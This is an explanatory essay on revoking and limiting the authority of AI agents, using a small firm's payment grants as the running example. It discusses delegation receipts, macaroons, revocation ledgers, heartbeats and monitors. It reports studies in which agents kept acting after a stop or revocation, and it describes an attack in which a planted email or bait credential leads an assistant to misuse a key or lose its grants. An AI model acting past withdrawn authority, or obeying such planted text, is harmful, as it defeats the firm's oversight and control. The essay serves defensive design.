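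Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, objects that the *operator*, the company that builds and runs the agent, controls the OAuth grant, so the user has to trust the operator to represent it honestly. Nelson proposes a *delegation receipt*, which the user signs with their own key before the agent acts. It contains the permitted actions, prohibitions that the operator cannot waive, a time window and a hash of the operator's instructions to the agent. If the operator later changes those instructions, they no longer match the hash.

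This would help a firm that rents its assistant from another company more than a firm that runs its own, because the second firm is both user and operator.

Delegation receipts don't suit grant 17 very well, because none of their required fields is for a maximum amount or a number of uses. Each permitted action is two pieces of text, an operation and a resource. A developer could put the $1,000 limit in the optional metadata, but the protocol requires programs to ignore metadata they don't recognise, so some gates would enforce the limit and others would silently ignore it.

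The draft also makes the agent, which it defines as the AI system, responsible for checking the receipt before acting, but the harness should do that check.

Rich Authorization Requests is a published internet standard, while the receipt protocol is an individual draft by one author, whose company, Authproof, offers a hosted version. The May version of Nelson's draft carries the usual notice that such drafts last at most six months and should be cited only as work in progress.

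### Passing on part of a permission

The assistant needs a way to pass on only some of its permissions. If it leaves stationery bills to a second agent, for example, that agent needs permission to pay the paper supplier but not the landlord. Bucci and colleagues argue that forbidding the assistant to pass on permissions at all would be a mistake, because agents would end up sharing credentials that are broader than necessary.

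*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential, called a macaroon, that any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. The paper calls each restriction a *caveat*. A macaroon relies on HMAC, which uses a hash function to compute a message authentication code from a secret key. Nobody can feasibly work out the key from the code.

1. The payment service has a secret key *K*. It picks an identifier *n* and calculates *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *n*).
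2. It adds the caveat *c*₁, "at most $1,000 per payment", by calculating *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁). It gives the assistant *n*, *c*₁ and *s*₁, but not *s*₀.
3. The assistant adds *c*₂, "only to the paper supplier's account", by calculating *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂). It gives the second agent *n*, *c*₁, *c*₂ and *s*₂, but not *s*₁.
4. The second agent sends all of this with a payment request. The service starts from *K*, repeats the calculation and compares its result with *s*₂. It then checks that the payment satisfies both caveats.

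The second agent can add another caveat because it has *s*₂, the key for the next step. To remove *c*₂ it would need *s*₁, which it cannot compute from *s*₂. Adding "at most $5,000" would achieve nothing, because the service requires every caveat to hold. Madden (2024) gives the same rule for expiry times, so the earliest applies when a holder adds one.

Narrowing the second agent's copy doesn't narrow the assistant's, because the assistant still has *s*₁. Anyone who steals a macaroon can use it within its caveats, so the harness should keep macaroons out of the model's text. Only the issuing service can check a macaroon, because checking requires *K*, which the service must keep secret because anyone with *K* could write a macaroon without the caveats.

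*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defines security for several constructions, and Birgisson and colleagues report that López-Alt completed proofs for three. Madden points out that macaroons have no official standard, which makes them harder to adopt.

Even if each copy of a grant is narrowed, the copies can together allow more than the original. Suppose the assistant has permission for three payments and creates two macaroons, each for three payments. Together they allow six. To prevent this, the service has to count every payment against grant 17, whichever agent makes it.

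### What a hash-chained log proves

The firm also needs a record of how its agents used their grants. In an append-only log, people may add entries but not change or remove them. A *hash chain* makes later changes detectable by including the hash of the previous entry in each new one. If *e*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, its hash is

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Changing entry 40 changes its hash, and therefore the hash of every later entry. If the firm's accountant wrote down the hash of entry 50 last month and someone alters entry 40 now, the new hash of entry 50 won't match the one the accountant recorded.

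Nelson's log also gives each entry a sequence number and a trusted timestamp, and the agent may not begin until the log confirms that it has received the entry. Nelson claims that nobody can insert or delete a record without creating an inconsistency that any monitor can detect. This is true only if someone outside has kept an earlier hash. Otherwise, whoever controls the log can change entry 40 and recalculate everything after it, or remove the last five entries. They can also show the accountant one version and the bank another, though the two would notice if they compared hashes.

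A hash chain is no evidence that an entry was true when written or that the log is complete. For example, a payment that bypassed the gate would leave no entry.

The log should also tie each payment to its grant. Bucci and colleagues describe a deployed system that signed permissions and requests separately, so an attacker could attach a different request to a valid set of permissions. The developers fixed this with one signature covering both.

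Corrections to the log should be new entries rather than edits to old ones. In *Mandato*, a person can approve an action that the gate has refused or referred for human review. The approval adds a signed record and leaves the original entry unchanged.

### Why deleting a grant is not enough

Suppose the firm changes supplier in November and the manager deletes grant 17 from the database. The assistant may still be able to use it in several ways:

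- A gate that looked up the grant a moment earlier may have cached the answer.
- If a disk fails the following week and the firm restores October's backup, grant 17 comes back.
- The second agent's macaroon still passes, because deleting a database row changes neither *K* nor the chain.

A *revocation ledger* is an append-only record of withdrawn grants. The manager withdraws grant 17 by adding an entry to the ledger, not by deleting the grant. The withdrawal is permanent, so if the firm returns to the old supplier, the manager approves a new grant with a new number.

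Let *R* be the set of withdrawn grants. The gate honours grant *g* only if it is genuine, unexpired and within its limits, and

({*g*} ∪ ancestors(*g*)) ∩ *R* = ∅

For a grant to be in force, the ledger must contain neither that grant nor any grant above it. Restoring October's backup no longer brings grant 17 back into force, as long as the backup didn't include the ledger. Two offices with different copies of the ledger can combine them in any order, because no entry cancels another.

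An old copy of the ledger would still be a problem because it would lack the latest withdrawals. The ledger therefore needs a version counter that rises with each entry. Each gate stores the highest version number it has received and rejects any copy of the ledger with a lower one.

The condition on ancestors produces *cascading revocation*. If the owner withdraws grant 4, which let the manager approve supplier payments, grant 17 and anything derived from it stop working. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the same effect for agents that delegate to sub-agents. When an agent loses its authority, its sub-agents lose theirs without separate instructions. The payment service has to look up the macaroon's identifier *n* to find which grant the macaroon came from.

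The owner can also use a counter to revoke many grants at once. The owner gives the manager's approvals an *epoch* number, and each grant carries the number that was current when the manager approved it. If someone steals the manager's phone, the owner raises the number from 6 to 7, and every grant from epoch 6 fails. The owner doesn't have to work out which grants the thief might have approved, but the manager has to approve the legitimate ones again.

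### A permission with two sources

Cascading revocation can remove too much authority. In an example from *ResidualAuth* (2026), an agent schedules a permitted data export, and the organisation then withdraws its grant to the agent's manager. The export should stop if it depended entirely on that grant, but go ahead if an independent grant also supports it. Before the withdrawal, a list of who can currently do what may look the same in both cases, so the system has to record each direct grant separately.

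If the owner and the manager both approve the electricity company, the firm should keep two grants, even though either would be enough.

Some actions need approval from several people together. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, handle this by recording every smallest set of approvals that is sufficient. A large payment might need the owner's approval, or the manager's and the accountant's together:

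{owner} or {manager, accountant}

If the manager's approval ends, the second set stops working but the first still works. Zhu and Wang require the system to switch the payment explicitly to the owner's approval before continuing. Otherwise, the agent might keep working under the manager's withdrawn authority just because it had another permission.

### Redell's intermediary

In 1974, David Redell described another way to revoke access in capability systems. The owner gives a program a capability for an intermediary that forwards requests to the resource, rather than one for the resource itself. To revoke access, the owner disconnects the intermediary, which also disables any copies the program has made of its capability, since they all lead to the same intermediary.

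The firm has something similar if the payment gate holds the bank's access key and the assistant has only a label. The manager can switch off one label at the gate without changing the key or finding every copy of the label. Each grant needs its own switch, because otherwise turning off payments to the paper supplier would also stop payments to the landlord.

Everything has to go through the intermediary, so payments stop whenever it breaks down. Macaroons and other tokens are popular partly because they avoid this dependence, but a service that accepts them without checking a central record may keep accepting one after it has been revoked.

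### Between the check and the payment

Even if a gate checks the ledger on every call, an action can still take effect after its grant is revoked. For example, the manager might revoke grant 17 a tenth of a second after the gate finds it valid, but before the bank receives the payment. Bucci and colleagues call this race between use and revocation unavoidable.

The firm can make the gap very short by having the gate check the ledger, count the payment and record it as sent in one indivisible operation. A revocation stops the payment only if it is recorded before that operation, and the firm can check the log to see which came first.

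Scheduled work leaves a much longer gap. Suppose the assistant schedules Friday's payment on Wednesday, and the manager withdraws the grant on Thursday. If the gate checked only on Wednesday, the bank will still pay. Zhu and Wang put a *fence* at the point of effect. In this example, the bank, or a program that releases the payment on Friday, refuses anything that depends on the withdrawn authority. If a service offers no way to inspect, block or expire pending work, their protocol reports the outcome as indeterminate instead of assuming success.

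This was tested in a test suite without any outside provider. Three runs that lacked a fence accepted a late action, while four others rejected it, including one after a restart.

Stopping an agent is not a reliable substitute for revoking its grants. Khan (2026) tested the approval, cancellation and timeout functions of six agent frameworks, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, in *Stop Means Stop*. None reliably prevented further effects after a stop. In some cases, a tool kept running in the background after the framework reported the run as cancelled. In all five frameworks with an approval step before an action, waiting for approval paused one branch of the work while a parallel branch continued. If the parallel branch includes a payment, a manager may click "reject" after the money has been sent.

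When live models ran in unmodified frameworks, an action went through despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. Khan then put a separate gate between the agents and their tools to hold actions during a pause and refuse them after a cancellation. It blocked every type of failure he had measured and added about a millisecond per write. Like any such gate, it works only for actions that pass through it.

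### How many calls get through

Caching saves time but lengthens the period in which a withdrawn grant still works. Suppose a group of agents makes *r* calls a second, a gate caches each answer for *C* seconds, and news of a withdrawal takes *P* seconds to reach the copy of the ledger that the gate consults. In the worst case, the gate looks up the grant just before the news arrives and then relies on that answer for another *C* seconds. The number of calls after revocation is at most

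*r*(*C* + *P*)

With 5 calls a second, a 60-second cache and 2 seconds of propagation, this is 5 × 62 = 310 calls.

If a service accepts a token until it expires and never looks it up, only the token's lifetime limits how long it can be used. At five calls per second, a ten-minute token allows up to 3,000 calls.

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes an alternative that doesn't depend on delivering a revocation message. A parent agent signs a short statement, or *heartbeat*, every few seconds, and its sub-agents must include a recent one in each request. When somebody shuts down the parent, the heartbeats stop and the sub-agents' credentials soon stop working. The longest possible delay before they do is the maximum accepted age of a heartbeat, plus the interval between heartbeats, plus any clock error.

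| Arrangement | Longest delay | Calls at 5 a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cache, 2 seconds of propagation | 2 seconds | 10 |
| Heartbeat every 10 seconds, accepted for 30 | 40 seconds | 200 |
| 60-second cache, 2 seconds of propagation | 62 seconds | 310 |
| Ten-minute token, never looked up | 600 seconds | 3,000 |

These are worst cases. If withdrawals come at random moments, the average is about 160 calls for the 60-second cache and 1,500 for the ten-minute token.

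Five calls a second is a plausible rate for a small group of agents. In Deochake's test, five workers using GPT-4o-mini made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds after their parent's shutdown, or about four a second. Their tokens lasted an hour, so at that rate they could have made about 14,000 calls before expiry. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) assumes a much busier system and estimates about 6,000 unauthorised calls in a 60-second window.

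For payments, the grant's limit on the number of payments reduces the damage more than a faster ledger would. Grant 17 allows three payments, so the assistant can make at most three after the manager withdraws the grant, even if its token is valid for ten minutes. The gates must share one count, because three gates with separate counts could allow nine payments. A limit is less useful for reading mail, where hundreds of calls may be normal, so it matters more there that withdrawal takes effect quickly.

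### When a revocation has taken effect

After the manager presses "withdraw", the screen may display a confirmation before every gate has stopped honouring the grant. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the withdrawal.
2. The sender queues a message about it.
3. The receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver stores it.
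5. Every gateway starts refusing calls and confirms this.
6. No further effects occur during a set observation period.

The researchers built a system with eight gateways, divided between two receivers, and cut the connection from one receiver to its four gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the withdrawal, so the sender saw no problem. But the four disconnected gateways allowed all 112 of their calls, out of 225 in total, and each call changed a file or a database. The researchers chose how to assign the calls, so the proportion doesn't indicate how often such failures happen.

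They repeated the test with an agent that chose its own calls, using GPT-4.1-mini. When the withdrawal reached every gateway, the agent made 31 more calls and all of them failed. When it was stored but not enforced, the agent made 344 calls, which caused 145 changes. The agent passed the benchmark's checks in only 4 of 60 runs, but it evidently kept making calls for as long as the gateways accepted them.

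Liu and colleagues also proved that the first four stages alone cannot show whether a revocation has worked, because they look the same whether or not every gateway has received it. The firm's screen should therefore show "recorded" at first and "in force" only when every gateway has confirmed the revocation. Even then, the firm should compare the bank statement with the log, because a gateway might confirm a revocation and still let a payment through.

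The firm may also need to tell people outside it when it revokes an agent's authority. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, revocation ends an agent's actual authority at common law, but the firm may still be bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith and hasn't heard about the revocation. If the assistant could place orders with the paper supplier, the manager should tell the supplier that the assistant can no longer do so.

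### Who may withdraw and who may restore

Under the no-widening rule, the manager, a monitoring program or the assistant itself may withdraw grant 17, but only a new approval from outside the model can replace it.

This is because a mistaken withdrawal only delays a payment until the manager approves a new grant, while a mistaken restoration could cost the firm $3,000, the most that grant 17 allows.

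Suppose a monitor withdraws the grant whenever something looks suspicious, and only a fraction *p* of its alarms are real. If a real attack would cost *L* and a needless interruption costs *C*, the withdrawals are worthwhile on average when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

With *L* at $3,000 and only one alarm in ten real, revoking a grant when the alarm sounds is worthwhile as long as an interruption costs less than about $333. A late stationery bill probably costs less than that. A monitor that could restore grants would have to be far more accurate.

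The asymmetry applies only to records that grant permissions. Deleting a rule that forbids payments abroad would widen the assistant's authority, so the model must not be able to delete it.

### If an attacker disables the agent

A stranger could get the firm's grants withdrawn by planting an email that leads the assistant to give up its permissions or do something that sets off an alarm.

*Optional Traps* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted a false credential as bait and revoked any agent that used it. In one test, three attacking agents lost access when they first used the bait, their 58 later requests failed, and other agents kept their access. In another, with no attacker involved, a legitimate agent lost its access because it used the bait it had found instead of the correct key in its instructions. A stranger could presumably try to cause the same mistake by putting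 such a credential in an email.

The objection is correct, but a stranger who can mislead the assistant can already stop it from working, for instance by convincing it that an invoice needs no payment. Tricking it into withdrawing a grant does little further harm, except that the withdrawal lasts until somebody restores the grant. A withdrawal is also easier to notice, provided the approval service notifies the manager directly instead of relying on the assistant to do so.

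The firm can limit the disruption by letting the assistant withdraw only its own grants and by keeping an alarm about one supplier from affecting the others. In *Optional Traps*, each agent had a separate signed identity, so revoking one couldn't cut off the rest. A monitor can also suspend a doubtful grant and refer it to the manager, as long as neither the monitor nor the assistant can lift the suspension.

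Repeated withdrawals could also wear the manager down. Bucci and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests may grant broad authority just to stop the interruptions, and an attacker might want this to happen. A replacement for grant 17 should therefore have the same limits as the original by default, and the screen should show why the old grant ended.

### When the ledger is unreachable

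A gate that cannot reach the ledger must either refuse calls or risk honouring withdrawn grants. An attacker who can interrupt the connection can therefore stop payments if the firm has chosen to refuse calls, or keep using a withdrawn grant if it has chosen to allow them.

Bucci and colleagues recommend refusing by default. They accept exceptions for emergencies and safety-critical systems, where stopping may do more harm than continuing, but say designers should decide on these exceptions in advance and justify them.

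The firm can also limit how old the gate's copy of the ledger may be. The gate in *Mandato* refuses calls once its copy is too old. At 5 calls a second, a limit of 60 seconds allows about 300 calls during an outage, and a limit of an hour allows 18,000. The firm could choose 60 seconds for payments and an hour for reading mail. It might reasonably require a fresh copy before any payment to a new account, since such payments are rare and can usually wait.

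Nelson's receipts have a setting that forbids use without an online revocation check, but it is off by default. Somebody who forgets to turn it on could leave an important permission usable offline. Requiring the check unless the approver opts out would be safer.

A sub-agent that stops receiving heartbeats automatically loses access, even if nobody has revoked anything. In Deochake's simulations with a 30-second limit, legitimate requests failed 0.15% of the time when the network lost 10% of heartbeats, and 1.24% when it lost 30%. Cutting the limit to 10 seconds raised the failure rate at 10% loss to 1.11%. A shorter limit reduces the delay after revocation but causes more needless refusals, so the firm has to choose between the two.

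### Tests with agents and designs on paper

Researchers have run some of these mechanisms with real language models. Others have proofs, simulations or only a specification:

| Mechanism | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Heartbeats and cascading revocation | Deochake ran them with GPT-4o-mini agents; in a hierarchy of 49 agents, the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds of the root's shutdown |
| Enforcement at several gateways | Liu and colleagues tested it with one agent, one model and ten tasks |
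| Holding actions after a stop | Khan tested it in six frameworks, some with live models |
| Revoking one agent after an alarm | *Optional Traps* tested it with small groups of agents |
| Epoch counters with fences | Zhu and Wang have proofs and a test suite without outside services |
| Macaroons | Birgisson and colleagues measured a prototype for web services, before agents of this kind existed |
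| Rich Authorization Requests | A published standard for OAuth in general, not designed for agents |
| Delegation receipts | An individual draft with an open-source implementation |

The tests mostly concern stopping agents quickly. There is less evidence about whether a small firm would keep its grants narrow, notice when one was no longer needed, and withdraw it. Those steps depend more on the manager than on the software.
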